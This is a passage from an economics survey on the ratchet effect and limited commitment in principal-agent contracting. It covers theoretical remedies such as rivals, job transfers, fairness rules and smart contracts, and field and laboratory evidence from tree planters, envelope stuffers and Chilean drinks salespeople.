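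The last column comes from their assumption that the principal would rather pool all its agents than serve only the efficient ones. The test still applies if efficient agents are somewhat more common than this assumption allows. For a range of higher shares of efficient agents, the best plan is unknown.

Patience alone does not keep the principal honest here, because a higher δ raises the value of future information and lengthens the reward phase in the same proportion. By contrast, Carmichael and MacLeod (2000), who studied worker cooperation and the ratchet effect, found that a firm's patience can help it overcome its commitment problem.

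Patience also helps a seller of durable goods, which can earn almost the full monopoly profit from a continuum of buyers by lowering its price very slowly (Ausubel and Deneckere 1989). Ekmekci and colleagues point out that a buyer reveals its valuation by buying and then leaves the market. The seller owes nothing to past customers, so it never has to weigh old debts against new information.

### What the collective threat depends on

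Ekmekci and colleagues consider only plans in which efficient agents come forward over time and everyone else gets the same contract. Doval and Skreta showed that, for a single agent, a device that reveals only a belief can reproduce any possible outcome, but nobody has proved a similar result for many agents. So the plans described here are the best of their kind, but a different kind might let the principal learn even when the test fails.

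The threat also works only if agents hear about each other's treatment. If only the victim saw a breach, the principal could exploit each agent that revealed itself without deterring the others. Agents would expect this and not reveal themselves in the first place. Ekmekci and colleagues suggest that an organisation with commitment problems might therefore benefit when its employees talk to each other about how it treats them.

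There must also always be more agents to come. With a fixed and finite number of agents, however large, the principal would eventually learn everything it ever will and then exploit everyone. The last agent due to reveal its private information would therefore withhold it, so the one before it would too, and so on. If the parties are patient enough, the only equilibrium outcome is pooling.

New arrivals solve this problem. If agents leave at a steady rate and others replace them, the principal can deal with a finite number at a time and still always have something to learn. If turnover is high enough, the principal can learn agents' costs even when those costs fail the test, because it gains little by exploiting an agent that will soon leave, and a breach would stop all future newcomers from revealing their costs. A retailer that keeps taking on new suppliers therefore has more reason to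 treat its existing ones fairly than a retailer that takes on none.

### When only the principal knows how far it can be trusted

So far, we have assumed that everyone knows what the principal would lose by breaking a promise. In practice, a company knows better than its suppliers how badly a lawsuit would hurt it. In *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, Hongcheng Li (2026) finds that when the parties deal only once, a principal with a lot to lose gets no benefit from this, even if most principals are like it.

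In Li's main example, the principal is a company that borrows from an investor. The company announces an interest rate r, and the investor then chooses an amount i to lend, which costs the investor i + i²/2 in total. The loan is worth 2i to the company. The company can either repay i + ri or default, in which case a court gives the investor any assets the company has.

Suppose first that the investor can see the company's assets. If the investor is sure of being repaid, it lends an amount i equal to the interest rate r, and the company gains r − r². This gain is highest at a rate of 50%, when the company borrows 0.5 and owes 0.75. The company can credibly offer that rate only if it has assets of at least 0.75. A strong company has enough assets to do so and gains 0.25. A weak company, with assets of 0.24, can credibly offer at most 20%, at which it borrows 0.2, owes 0.24 and gains 0.16.

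If only the company knows its assets, a weak company could offer a 50% rate, borrow 0.5, default and gain 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. The investor therefore can't take a high rate as a sign that the company is strong.

Strong and weak companies could perhaps all offer the same high rate, with only the weak ones defaulting. Suppose 90% of companies are strong, with assets of 1, and all offer 50%. The investor allows for the defaults and lends 0.35. A strong company then gains 0.175 and a weak one gains 0.46.

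But a strong company could offer 34% instead. If the investor were sure of being repaid at that rate, it would lend 0.34, and the strong company would gain about 0.22. A weak company would gain only 0.44, less than before, because it never pays the interest and cares only about the size of the loan. Only a strong company could benefit from offering the lower rate, so a sensible investor should conclude that it is facing one. This way of interpreting an unexpected offer is called the Intuitive Criterion. The strong companies would then all switch to 34%, and the arrangement would collapse.

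The only remaining outcome is that every company offers 20% and gains 0.16, as if all were known to be weak, even if weak companies are very rare. A strong company gains nothing by offering other terms, because the investor can always suspect that the offer comes from a weak company. Li proves that, for any range of types, the principal earns what the one with the least commitment power would earn if everyone knew its type. So a credit rating helps a company only by showing that its assets are above some minimum, and all companies with the same rating borrow on the terms the weakest of them would get.

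Companies in this model borrow only once, so a strong company can't prove itself by repaying. In repeated dealings, the agent can learn about the principal from its past behaviour. Marina Halac's *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) considers a principal that privately knows its outside option (how well it could do outside the relationship), and so how much it would lose if the relationship ended. When the principal has the bargaining power, it wants to understate its outside option so that the agent believes it needs the relationship and works hard for promised payments, which the principal later withholds. When the agent has the bargaining power, the principal wants to overstate its outside option to get better terms.

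In *Trust and Betrayals*, Pei (2018) studies a patient seller that deals with a series of short-sighted buyers. Only the seller knows how much it gains by betraying a buyer's trust. Pei finds a formula for the most that the seller can earn in equilibrium. As the smallest gain from betrayal that buyers consider possible approaches zero, this maximum approaches what the seller could earn by publicly committing to its best mixture of honesty and betrayal. The seller reaches the maximum by gradually building a reputation and then gradually exploiting it.

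In Li's model, the principal's terms depend on the least trustworthy type it might be, while in Pei's limit a nearly trustworthy type helps the others earn more. Repetition may not explain all of this difference, because Pei's formula describes the seller's best equilibrium, while the Intuitive Criterion leaves Li's principal with its worst equilibrium. Li suggests that earlier papers may have found private information more useful partly because of the equilibria they selected.

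## Which laws, rivals and contract terms make the promise credible?

An agent has less to fear from revealing its cost if it can take its skills elsewhere, or if something outside the relationship, such as a statute, a court or a computer program, limits what the principal can do afterwards. Some of these arrangements reduce the principal's gain from exploiting an honest agent, and others stop an inefficient agent from collecting an advance payment and leaving. In the two-period supplier example with δ = 1, the principal earns 38.5 with one-period contracts and 40 with full commitment, so a fully credible promise would raise its earnings by 1.5.

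### Rivals who bid for the agent

Until now, an agent that left the principal earned nothing. Suppose instead that several rival buyers want its goods in the second period, although each unit is worth 2 less to them than to the principal. Competition makes them pay what the goods are worth to them. An efficient agent would make 6 units for them and earn 18, while an inefficient one would make 4 and earn 8.

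With rivals, the principal must leave a profit of 18 to an agent it knows is efficient. It must leave 8 to an agent it believes is inefficient, so it offers that agent 32 for 6 units. An efficient agent posing as inefficient would earn 20 from this offer, a gain of only 2, compared with 12 when there were no rivals. The principal can offset this gain by adding 2 to the first payment, and it can keep the usual outputs of 8 and 4. If the rivals valued the goods as highly as the principal does, posing would gain the agent nothing.

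The rivals don't need to know what the agent did in the first period. They pay for output, so an efficient agent, which produces at lower cost, earns more from them. Kanemoto and Macleod (1992), in *The Ratchet Effect and the Market for Secondhand Workers*, showed that competition for older workers makes efficient piece rates possible. Rivals that do observe early output can create the opposite problem. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2010), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, note that workers who want to impress the market may put in more effort early in their careers than is efficient.

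This protection reduces the principal's second-period profit from 25 to 12 on average and its total profit to 31, so the principal would not invite rivals in just to make its promises credible.

Competition can also encourage agents to reveal information by increasing turnover. Charness and colleagues argue that workers have little reason to hide their ability from an employer they may never meet again. Suppose the agent in the supplier example has only an even chance of dealing with the same principal in the second period, regardless of what it reveals. Misrepresenting its type then gains it 6 on average instead of 12, so the two outputs need to differ by only 3 units. The usual outputs already differ by 4.

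Outside offers protect an agent's advantage only if the agent can take it to another employer. Suppose the unit cost is 2 because the principal's machine is good. A rival would pay the operator of a good machine no more than the operator of a bad one, so the agent again gains 12 by posing. Robert Gibbons had shown that piece rates are inefficient when the employer doesn't know how difficult the job is. Kanemoto and Macleod suggest that the two results together may explain why piece rates are common in farm work and sales but less common in manufacturing. That is plausible, but factories may also avoid piece rates because one worker's output depends on everyone else's.

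Carmichael and MacLeod, in *Worker cooperation and the ratchet effect*, are more pessimistic about workers who discover better techniques. They find that under competition firms inevitably cut the piece rate and workers keep their ideas to themselves, while some firms facing less competition can get their workers to cooperate. They find support in the history of nineteenth-century English cotton spinning. The conflict with Kanemoto and Macleod may be smaller than it looks, because when a worker leaves, the employer loses the worker's talent but can keep using any technique the worker found.

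### Moving the agent to another job

If the private information is about the job, the principal can move the agent to another one. In *Job transfers and incentives in complex organizations*, Ickes and Samuelson (1987) ask why Soviet enterprises and the US military routinely transferred people between jobs, although this wasted job-specific skills. They argue that someone in a productive job has a reason to hide how productive it is, so that the employer doesn't demand more later. Someone who is about to move won't have to meet those demands, and so has less reason to hide it.

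Suppose each machine has a unit cost of 2 or 4, only its operator knows which, and operators change machines after the first period. An operator then loses nothing later by revealing its first machine's cost, so the ordinary menu works and earns the principal 20. In the second period the principal knows every machine's cost and pays the new operators only that cost. If moving operators were free, the principal would earn 25 in that period and 45 in total. This is more than the 40 it could earn if it had full commitment but kept operators on the same machines, because each operator now has private information for one period instead of two.

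Moving people raises costs because a new operator is less skilled. If inexperience adds 0.5 to the unit cost, the principal's total falls to 41.6. If it adds 1, the total falls to 38.5, the same as the principal would earn by leaving everyone in place under one-period contracts.

The principal also has to go through with transferring operators, though by the second period it would rather keep them where they are. By then it knows the machine's cost and has an experienced operator who will work for no profit, so keeping that operator would earn it 25 instead of 21.6. But operators who expect to stay will hide their machines' costs, so the transfers have to follow a rule that managers can't waive. Transfers also don't help when the private information is about the worker, because a talented worker is still talented in the next job.

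### A duty to treat the firm fairly

A regulated electricity or telephone company often has no rival buyer for its services, and its regulator can't transfer it. The law may still limit what the regulator does. Under Baron and Besanko's proposed fairness arrangement, the regulator must let the firm at least break even on the cost it has revealed, and the firm agrees in return not to quit.

This lets the regulator take the whole rent of an honest firm, but a firm that falsely claims to be efficient to collect the first payment loses money later. In the supplier example, the principal still has to pay an efficient agent 12 in advance, which brings the first payment to 36 for 8 units. An inefficient agent could take this contract and make 4, but it would then have to supply another 8 units for 16, the fair terms for an efficient agent, and lose 16. It therefore declines the contract, and the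 principal can keep the usual outputs of 8 and 4. The principal earns 39 instead of 38.5, and an efficient agent earns 20 instead of 18. Baron and Besanko also give an example in which both the regulator and the firm prefer fairness to a policy that is feasible without commitment.

Fairness also removes the obstacle to separating a continuous range of types. Let m again be the change in a firm's first-period profit for each unit by which it exaggerates its initial cost β. Deterring exaggeration still requires m + δ ≤ 0. But a firm that understates β can no longer quit, so it must make up the difference with extra effort, which lowers its payoff by δ per unit. Deterring understatement therefore requires only m + δ ≥ 0 instead of m ≥ 0. Both conditions hold when m = −δ. According to Laffont and Tirole, the regulator may not want to separate every type, but it always wants to separate the lowest-cost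 types from one another.

Baron (1991) adds in *Information, Incentives, and Commitment in Regulatory Mechanisms* that sunk investment can have the same effect. Suppose customers repay the firm for its equipment over several years, and the firm loses the unpaid balance if it quits. The inefficient agent in the example gains only 4 by taking the money and quitting, so an unpaid balance of 4 is enough to stop it.

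American law offers some support for such arrangements. In *Smyth v. Ames*, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires a fair return on assets used in regulated service. But the meaning of "fair" has varied. During the inflation of the 1970s, many states began to value assets at their original cost instead of their current value, which held rates down. Courts mostly check whether a regulator followed correct procedure and leave the substance of its decision alone. The law can also forbid long promises. For example, the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act limited automatic price adjustments for electric utilities to four years and required a review at least every two years.

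Fairness has several drawbacks. The regulator has to pay more at the start, and it may prefer to set the same price for a range of costs, so that it learns less. Baron also shows that it will exploit what it does learn when costs change. In one of his examples, a firm's second marginal cost is equally likely to be anything between zero and its first. A regulator with full commitment would set the second price at 1.5 times marginal cost, but one bound only by fairness sets it at twice marginal cost, because a higher price reduces the firm's rent on its new information. Firms also invest less when they expect the regulator to take the resulting rents.

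### Damages and the threat of leaving

Private parties can combine court remedies with the threat to stop trading. Martimort and colleagues show that only the total matters, so the damages both sides would face plus the future trade they would lose must outweigh what they could gain by cheating.

Consider the open-ended supplier relationship in which the agent's cost is known to be 2 and no court can verify delivery. The threat of ending it was enough if the cost of today's output, 16, was no more than 32δ/(1 − δ), which required a δ of one third. If a court could also impose damages totalling 8, the condition would be

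16 ≤ 8 + 32δ/(1 − δ)

and a δ of one fifth would be enough. This helps because courts cap damages, so the parties can make up the shortfall with future business.

Private information makes the condition harder to meet. The buyer must pay an efficient seller well for revealing its cost, so an inefficient seller may claim to be efficient, collect the money and then breach the contract. The best contract therefore delays the efficient seller's payments and starts with small volumes, and both payments and volumes grow over time. The buyer at first asks the efficient seller for too little, whereas with one-period contracts the principal at first asked an efficient agent for too much, 9 units instead of 8. The efficient seller's output reaches the efficient level only once an inefficient seller has nothing to gain by breaching. The inefficient seller's output remains permanently below its level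 in the ordinary one-period menu.

Martimort and colleagues see the same tension in construction. A contractor needs cash at the start to hire subcontractors and buy equipment, but a client that pays early may lose its money. Clients therefore ask for advance payment bonds, which cover them if the contractor defaults. Critics of the original arrangement for the Channel Tunnel complained that it paid out too much too soon.

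### Promises that bind in only one direction

A principal may find it easier to promise that terms will not get worse for the agent than to promise that they will never change. Suppose it commits to never paying less for a given quantity than it paid last time. It can then offer 26 for 8 units in the first period, knowing it will have to pay 26 again. These are the same terms as in the long-term contract that can be renegotiated, and the principal again earns 39.

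The two arrangements are equivalent here because both rule out breach but allow improvements in the terms, such as raising an inefficient agent's output from 4 units to 6.

*Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales*, by Devanur, Peres and Sivan, studies a similar promise, under which a seller can't raise its price after a purchase. With this promise, the seller who rents to the same buyer for ten periods can charge about 3.31 from the first period. A high-value buyer accepts, and a low-value buyer waits one period for a price of 3. The seller earns 20.5, compared with 20.0 without the promise and 26.1 with full commitment. But if the seller starts at 3, the promise prevents it from testing the buyer with a higher price later.

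### Leaving part of the contract open

A principal sometimes gains by making a weaker commitment. Regulators often offer every firm the same contract, because a long menu of contracts takes a lot of work to write. *Contracting with endogenously incomplete commitment* (Tangerås and Gick, 2023) shows that such a regulator may do better by adding an escape clause that lets the firm cancel the contract and receive a new offer.

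Suppose the principal in the supplier example deals with the agent only once and can write just one contract in advance. The best contract for both types is 6 units for 24, which earns the principal 18. The principal could instead write a contract for 8 units at 28, let any agent with a high cost cancel it, and then offer that agent 6 units for 24. An efficient agent earns 12 either way, so it may as well keep the original contract, and only inefficient agents cancel. The principal earns 19, only 1 less than with a full menu.

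The missing 1 is what the principal loses by leaving the second offer open. When the principal makes that offer, the efficient agents have already chosen, so nothing stops the principal from buying the efficient quantity of 6 units instead of 4. Efficient agents foresee this and demand a larger rent. A broader clause gives more firms a contract that suits them, but it raises that rent further.

Tangerås and Gick find that, with many cost types, the clause should cover the highest costs. The firms that use it won't report their costs precisely, since the regulator would use the reports against them. The regulator makes at most two different new offers, however many types the clause covers. A vague clause is therefore almost as good as a detailed one when no single cost is very likely. The Swedish Electricity Act has a clause of this kind. A network company can ask for a higher revenue cap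 if circumstances justify a substantial increase, and the act specifies almost nothing about the new cap.

### A contract that the seller can replace but won't

The seller of a durable machine faces a harder problem because, by the Coase conjecture, it earns barely more than the low valuation if it can change its price often. Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes (2023), in *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture*, showed that the seller can avoid this without binding itself. Each period, it can keep last period's contract or replace it with a new one.

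Take the earlier example, in which 80% of buyers value the machine at 50 and the rest at 30. The seller sets up a program that works as follows:

1. The buyer reports its valuation to the program. The seller never sees the report.
2. If the buyer reports 50, the program immediately sells it the machine for 31.3 with a probability of 7/8. If the buyer reports 30, nothing happens yet.
3. In every later period, the program sells to a remaining buyer with some small probability, at whatever valuation the buyer reported.

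Of every 100 buyers, 70 get the machine at once. The other 30 consist of 10 unlucky high-value buyers and 20 low-value ones.

Without the program, the seller would now cut its price to 30. It can still drop the program and do that, but it would lose the information buyers have already reported. The seller doesn't know which of the 30 buyers have the high value, and those buyers would not admit it again if they could gain by denying it. Even if the seller could fully commit from then on, no new contract could earn more than 30 per buyer, since a price of 50 would attract only a third of them. The old program already has the reports and charges each buyer its full valuation, which averages 36.7. It sells slowly, but just fast enough that keeping it is worth slightly more than 30 per buyer.

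The slow sales also remove high-value buyers' incentive to underreport. A buyer that reports 50 has a 7/8 chance of gaining 18.7, for an expected gain of 16.4. If it reported 30 instead, it would eventually gain 20, but the wait would reduce the value of that gain to 16.4 too.

| Discount factor between offers | Seller's gain from posted prices | Seller's gain from the program | Chance of a sale in each later period |
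|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 31.0 | 30.9 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 4.5% |
| 0.999 | 30.01 | 30.9 | 0.45% |

The seller's gain from the program stays at 30.9 however often it can change its offer. Brzustowski and colleagues prove in general that the most the seller can earn in equilibrium exceeds the low valuation by an amount that doesn't depend on the discount factor. In the example, the improvement is small compared with the 40 that full commitment would bring. The delay also destroys 18% of the social value of selling to a low-value buyer.

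The program has to hide the reports from the seller, as the sealed device does by showing only a belief. If the seller could read them, it would immediately sell to everyone who had reported 30. High-value buyers would expect this and report 30 too.

### Can a program rule out renegotiation?

*Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (Holden and Malani, 2019) describes a stronger device, a program that the parties can't replace even if both want to. A blockchain is a shared record, kept on many computers, that nobody can alter without enormous computing power. A contract written as code on a blockchain can make payments automatically, and Holden and Malani argue that it could impose damages that the parties can't renegotiate and no court can reverse.

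The main concern is hold-up, in which one party invests in a relationship and the other then demands better terms. In a well-known case, a salmon cannery took fishermen from San Francisco to Alaska for $50 each for the season plus two cents a fish. Once there, the fishermen refused to work for less than $100. One court enforced the increase, but an appeals court rejected it. Judges find it hard to tell whether a party is exploiting its position or responding to a real change in circumstances. If the parties could commit to a procedure that protects the investment or brings out the facts, they would depend less on the judge. Ordinary contracts often fail to provide this commitment because courts strike down penalties and the parties agree to waive them.

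In the supplier example, the code would have to hold an inefficient agent to 4 units in the second period, although moving to 6 would give the parties 2 more to share. A fine that one party pays to the other would not prevent the move, because the recipient could hand it back. If the agent delivered more than 4 units, the code would have to destroy a deposit of more than 2 or send it to an unrelated third party.

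But the code also needs an accurate record of how many units the agent delivered. Gans (2019), in *The Fine Print in Smart Contracts*, calls this the fundamental challenge, because the contract is digital and the trade usually isn't. A blockchain shows that nobody has changed an entry, but not that the entry was true. In the supplier example, both parties would want to trade 6 units and falsely record 4. Code should work better against breach, because the victim wants the truth recorded.

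Gans also shows how better records could help when a party might not perform. Suppose a seller spends 16 to deliver, pays damages of 24 if it is challenged and hasn't delivered, and spends 4 to prove delivery in court if it is challenged and has. The seller delivers only if the buyer challenges at least 80% of the time. If secure digital records made proof free, challenging two thirds of the time would be enough, which would save the buyer money and make more contracts worthwhile.

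Holden and Malani accept that legislators or courts might ban such contracts, but think it unlikely because both parties want them at the start. A contract that nobody can change also prevents changes that would be desirable for unforeseen reasons.

### When enforcement is a matter of chance

Most real promises are only partly credible. Suppose a court fails to enforce the second-period payment in the supplier example with probability λ, in which case the principal pays an efficient agent only its cost. The principal has to give the agent 12 on average for revealing its cost early. It can pay 8 of this in advance without tempting an inefficient agent. To provide the other 4 on average, it must promise a later bonus of 4/(1 − λ), which is 8 if the court enforces the promise half the time. An inefficient agent would not stay for a later bonus of 16 or less, so the principal can keep the usual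 outputs and earn 39 as long as the court enforces at least a quarter of such promises.

Unreliable enforcement does more damage in *The Screening Cost of Liquidity* (Sun, 2026). A supplier needs working capital and has to borrow, at a high rate, whatever the buyer doesn't advance. An advance saves interest but attracts good and bad suppliers equally, while a later payment that depends on measured performance attracts mainly good ones. When the later payment is reliable and borrowing costs are moderate, the buyer in Sun's numerical example advances 27% of the working capital. The advance rises with the probability that the buyer will renege. If the buyer is certain to renege, the advance is the whole payment, and the contract no longer distinguishes good suppliers from bad.

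Both calculations use a fixed chance of reneging. But a principal that decides whether to pay will be more tempted to renege the more it has promised, so it can't make up for weak enforcement simply by promising more.

A principal might choose to leave its promise uncertain. *Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) models an agent who privately knows whether the state of the world is low or high, and a principal who chooses an action between 0 and 1. The agent always wants a high action, while the principal wants 0 in the low state and 1 in the high state. A fully committed principal can get the truth only by making the agent indifferent between its messages, but then the agent loses nothing by sending meaningless messages.

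Now suppose the principal commits to choose 0 after the message "low" and 1 after "high", but the commitment binds only half the time. The rest of the time, the principal does what seems best given the message. If the messages carry any information, the agent must still be indifferent between them, since it would otherwise always send the better one. The committed action gives the agent one point more after "high", so the discretionary action must give it one point more after "low". That happens only if the agent always misreports the state, saying "low" when it is high and "high" when it is low, which lets the principal learn the state perfectly.

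The committed half of the decisions are then exactly wrong, so this plan is not the best one. Iakovlev finds that the principal should follow its rule in most cases and use discretion only often enough to keep the messages informative. One application is automated lending or bail decisions with occasional human review. The model has no payments and only one period, so the agent has no later rent to protect. It also assumes that the agent doesn't send the same message in every state, though partial commitment can't prevent this.

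## What do experiments and field data show?

Workers were hiding their productivity long before economists had a theory of it. In 1931 Stanley Mathewson quoted a worker who had decided "never to work at anything like full capacity" after learning that superiors expect more whenever they find they can get more (cited in Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete, 2025, *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*). *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (Cardella and Depew, 2016) repeats another of Mathewson's cases, in which a man fitting brass plates found he could easily beat the usual number. His workmates warned him that if the boss noticed, everyone would have to keep up with him and the rates would fall.

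These accounts, like the story of the Levi's workers who hid finished stock, show what workers feared. They don't show how much output was lost, because nobody knew how much the workers could have produced. Bhaskar notes that workers in such studies punished colleagues who produced too much. They may have been protecting the piece rate or may have thought it unfair to make slower colleagues look bad, and their behaviour would look the same either way.

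### Do agents hide what they can do?

In a laboratory, the experimenter can assign each subject a type and so knows who is hiding theirs. Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming Against Managers in Incentive Systems*, had Chinese students and Chinese managers play a two-period game between a firm and a planner. The managers knew the situation from their own work. A productive firm could choose its most profitable output in the first period, or produce less and hope for an easier target in the second.

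Productive firms tended to hold back, but they learned to do so only gradually, and some never did. When Cooper and colleagues raised the stakes fivefold, more subjects held back from the start. Describing the game in terms of planners and managers instead of neutral language also made the managers play more strategically, but it made almost no difference to the students. So models in which every agent foresees the principal's response probably describe experienced people better than beginners.

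Subjects in that game held back by choosing a smaller number. Cardella and Depew asked people to do actual work, putting fund-raising letters into envelopes for two ten-minute periods. Their 229 participants came from a database of volunteers at Texas Tech University. One group earned 20 cents per envelope throughout, so its members had no reason to hide how fast they could work. They averaged 34.6 envelopes in the first period and 44.6 in the second. In a second group, anyone who completed more than 29 envelopes in the first period would earn only 10 cents each in the second. Under this rule, an average worker would make $11.38 by working at full speed in both periods and $14.72 by stopping at 29 in the first.

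| What could reduce the second-period rate | Workers | Average first-period output | Share completing 29 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42 | 34.6 | 24% |
| The worker's own output | 45 | 29.4 | 71% |
| The output of a group of seven | 42 | 33.5 | 29% |
| The output of a group of seven who could talk first | 49 | 31.7 | 53% |

When their output could affect their own rate, 29% of workers completed more than 29 envelopes, compared with 76% when it had no consequences. About six in ten of those able to pass that threshold therefore seem to have held back. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because 16 of the 45 workers whose rate was at stake stopped at exactly 28 or 29, compared with one of the other 42.

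The workers who faced the threshold were also slower afterwards, completing 39.8 envelopes in the second period. A lower rate of pay explains little of this. Cardella and Depew later paid 51 other people 20 cents in the first period and 10 cents in the second, regardless of their output, and these people still averaged 43.6. Cardella and Depew attribute the remaining gap of 3.8 envelopes, or 9%, to missed practice. Posing as a slow worker therefore made people slower, unlike in the supplier example, where an efficient agent that poses as inefficient stays efficient.

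### Tree planters who could influence their pay

Students who know the exact threshold and work for twenty minutes differ from a real workforce. *Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm* (Bellemare and Shearer, 2014) reports an experiment in a Canadian tree-planting firm whose workers didn't know they were taking part. The firm pays more per tree on difficult ground. The manager usually inspects a block of land, announces a rate and keeps to it.

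For the experiment, the manager chose two pairs of blocks with matching conditions. On the first block of each pair, he committed to 16 cents a tree as usual. On the second, he said he hadn't had time to inspect the land properly. Planters would start at 16 cents, but if their average output over the first two or three days was lower than on the earlier block, he would raise the rate and apply the increase to the trees already planted. Planters could therefore gain by working slowly at first, so that the land seemed harder to plant than it was.

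| | Short block | Long block |
|---|---|---|
| Planters | 15 | 8 |
| Planned length of the job | 5 days | 10 days |
| Trees per planter per day, rate fixed at 16 cents | 1,667 | 1,821 |
| Trees per planter per day, rate open to revision | 1,565 | 1,245 |
| Trees per planter per day after a rise to 20 cents | 1,910 | 1,649 |

After allowing for weather and differences between planters, Bellemare and Shearer estimate that output fell by 265 trees a day on the short block and 571 on the long one. The fall was 19% for the two blocks together. They report the fall on the long block as both 30% and 39.6%, but 571 is 31% of the 1,821 trees a day planted there at the fixed rate.

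Holding back paid well, although the planters didn't know in advance how large the rise would be. On the long block, they gave up about $276 each over the three trial days, while the extra 4 cents was worth about $610 over the ten days they expected to work. But a planter who held back alone would have borne the whole cost and lowered the eight-person average by only an eighth of the reduction, so the planters had to cooperate. On the short block, most of the fall came on the second day, after they had had time to talk.

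This experiment comes closest to the theory because the firm varied its commitment to the rate while keeping the starting rate the same. But it was small, with 23 planters and one pair of blocks for each length of job, and some planters may simply have disliked working for an uncertain rate. The planters also planted fewer trees on the long block at 20 cents than they had at a fixed 16 cents. Bellemare and Shearer suggest that the planters didn't want to reveal that they had been holding back, but the higher rate may also have let them earn a similar income with less effort.

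These planters were hoping for a rise, while the workers in the factory stories feared a cut. According to Bojilov and colleagues, effort fell by around 20% in both situations in the tree-planting experiments, which include a later one by Shearer (2022). When planters faced a possible cut, the firm had started with an unusually high rate and said it would lower the rate if earnings turned out "too high".

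Schools can face the same incentive when their targets depend on earlier results. Hugh Macartney (2016) studied a scheme that paid schools a bonus if their pupils' scores grew enough, so a good result one year made the next year's target harder. Bojilov and colleagues report that he found lower pupil performance under such schemes, consistent with teachers reducing effort. He could measure the effect only for whole schools, because he couldn't observe each teacher's contribution.

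The scheme itself tied the new target to the old result, so this could happen without any school authority breaking a promise. Macartney's evidence therefore concerns the harm from using past performance to set targets, which a principal facing constant types would avoid if it could fully commit. It doesn't show whether the authority could make that commitment.

### Do principals use what they learn?

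Agents have reason to hide private information only if principals would exploit it, and principals don't always do so. In a laboratory game by Ananish Chaudhuri (1998), principals set output quotas and agents chose how much to produce. Most agents revealed their type in the first period, and principals seldom responded with a higher quota. Charness and colleagues suspect that the game was too complicated, and described too abstractly, for the subjects to learn how to play it. The envelope and tree-planting experiments can't show whether principals would exploit what agents reveal, because the researchers had decided in advance how pay would respond to output.

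Bojilov and colleagues have better evidence from CCU, the largest drinks producer in Chile. About half of a salesperson's pay there depended on sales relative to a monthly goal. Until August 2016, supervisors in the beer and soft-drink divisions set these goals as they saw fit. They used the 2015 records to measure how strongly each supervisor raised a goal after a good month. On average, a salesperson who beat a goal by 10% received a new goal 6.2% higher than one who had just met it. Supervisors varied widely, with 90% of the estimates between about 1% and 10%, but most clearly raised goals after good results.

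If a new customer moves into a salesperson's district, a goal that is 10% higher may be no harder to reach, so raising the goal isn't necessarily exploitation. *The Ratchet Effect*, a *Management Science* study of managers and executives, shows that earlier tests could find a ratchet effect where there was none. It instead tests whether good performance makes managers see their next target as harder, using nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019.

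Records of pay rates can also miss exploitation, because a firm can get around a promise not to cut a rate by leaving the rate unchanged but paying it to fewer workers. Cardella and Depew note that the firm can give the job to new workers at a lower rate, move the old workers to jobs that pay less, or reclassify the job.

### When supervisors lost their discretion

In August 2016, CCU moved the beer and soft-drink salespeople into its central sales division, where a published formula set everyone's goals. Salespeople who had worked under harsh supervisors now had less reason to fear that a good month would raise their goals, while those who had worked under lenient supervisors had more. Bojilov and colleagues reasoned that if this fear had been holding sales back, the first group should have improved more.

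Bojilov and colleagues followed about 320 salespeople from January 2016 to July 2017. After the company began setting their goals by formula, sales grew by about 19% more under supervisors who had raised goals one standard deviation more strongly. The response came within a month and was about the same for people with and without higher education. Salespeople elsewhere in the company who had already been working under the formula showed no such pattern.

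The formula committed CCU to a fixed rule for using past performance, but it kept the ratchet. For every extra 100 pesos a salesperson sold, it added 25 pesos to the next month's goal, 15 to the goal two months later, 10 to the goal three months later and 50 to the goal for the same month a year later. Over a year, these increases added up to the full amount of the extra sale. Bojilov and colleagues calculate that completely removing supervisors' ratcheting would raise sales by 34–39%, but they treat this as an upper bound because few firms could credibly promise to ignore past sales.

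They also find that going from no ratcheting to some reduces sales about twice as much as going from an average amount to a lot. A firm that merely asks its harshest supervisors to be more moderate may therefore recover only a small part of the lost sales.

The main weakness is that many things changed at CCU at once. Harsh supervisors may have been worse managers in other ways, and centralisation may have corrected those faults too. Bojilov and colleagues tested for this using supervisors' answers to a survey about the difficulties of the reorganisation, and their estimates hardly changed. A second comparison provides weaker support. A few per cent of salespeople changed supervisors each month even before August 2016, and their sales should have fallen when they moved to a harsher one. The estimated effect has the right sign but is at most half as large as the main one and too imprecise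 to distinguish from zero. Bojilov and colleagues attribute the imprecision to the small number of moves.

Other evidence from CCU suggests that salespeople understood their position. In 2013, Francisco Brahm and Joaquín Poblete ran an experiment there that lowered the goal for one group of products and raised it for another. Lower goals gave salespeople more to gain from extra sales. Salespeople whose supervisors didn't ratchet sold more of the products with the lower goal, while those with the harshest supervisors sold less of them, as one would expect if they feared losing an easy goal. In a document from pay negotiations in 2017, union leaders called the goal system a "brake on sales".

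Daily records from after the change support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Salespeople who had reached between 90% and 100% of their monthly goal sold 11.8% less per day than those below 80%, and those above 120% sold 27% less. But the company's commission levelled off at high sales and stopped rising at 125% of the goal, so salespeople would have slowed down as they approached that point even if their future goals had been fixed.

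### Which remedies work?

Competition is the remedy for the ratchet effect with the strongest laboratory support. In the experiment by Charness and colleagues, a worker chose high or low output, and the firm could then charge a high or low fee for the next period. Many able workers chose low output to avoid the higher fee. This ratchet effect almost disappeared when either firms or workers had to compete. Competition between firms protects an able worker who reveals their ability, as the theory of outside offers predicts. Competition between workers helps because it leaves an able worker with little extra income to protect by hiding their ability.

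Farm contracts may be an example of this outside the laboratory. Douglas Allen and Dean Lueck (1999) compared agreements between landowners and tenant farmers and found little sign of ratcheting. Bojilov and colleagues suggest that strong competition may be the reason, and note that CCU, where the ratchet effect is large, faces little competition for its workers. Another explanation, from Cardella and Depew, is that Allen and Lueck's comparison of new and existing tenants could miss a ratchet effect if landowners match particular farmers with particular contracts, since it assumes they don't.

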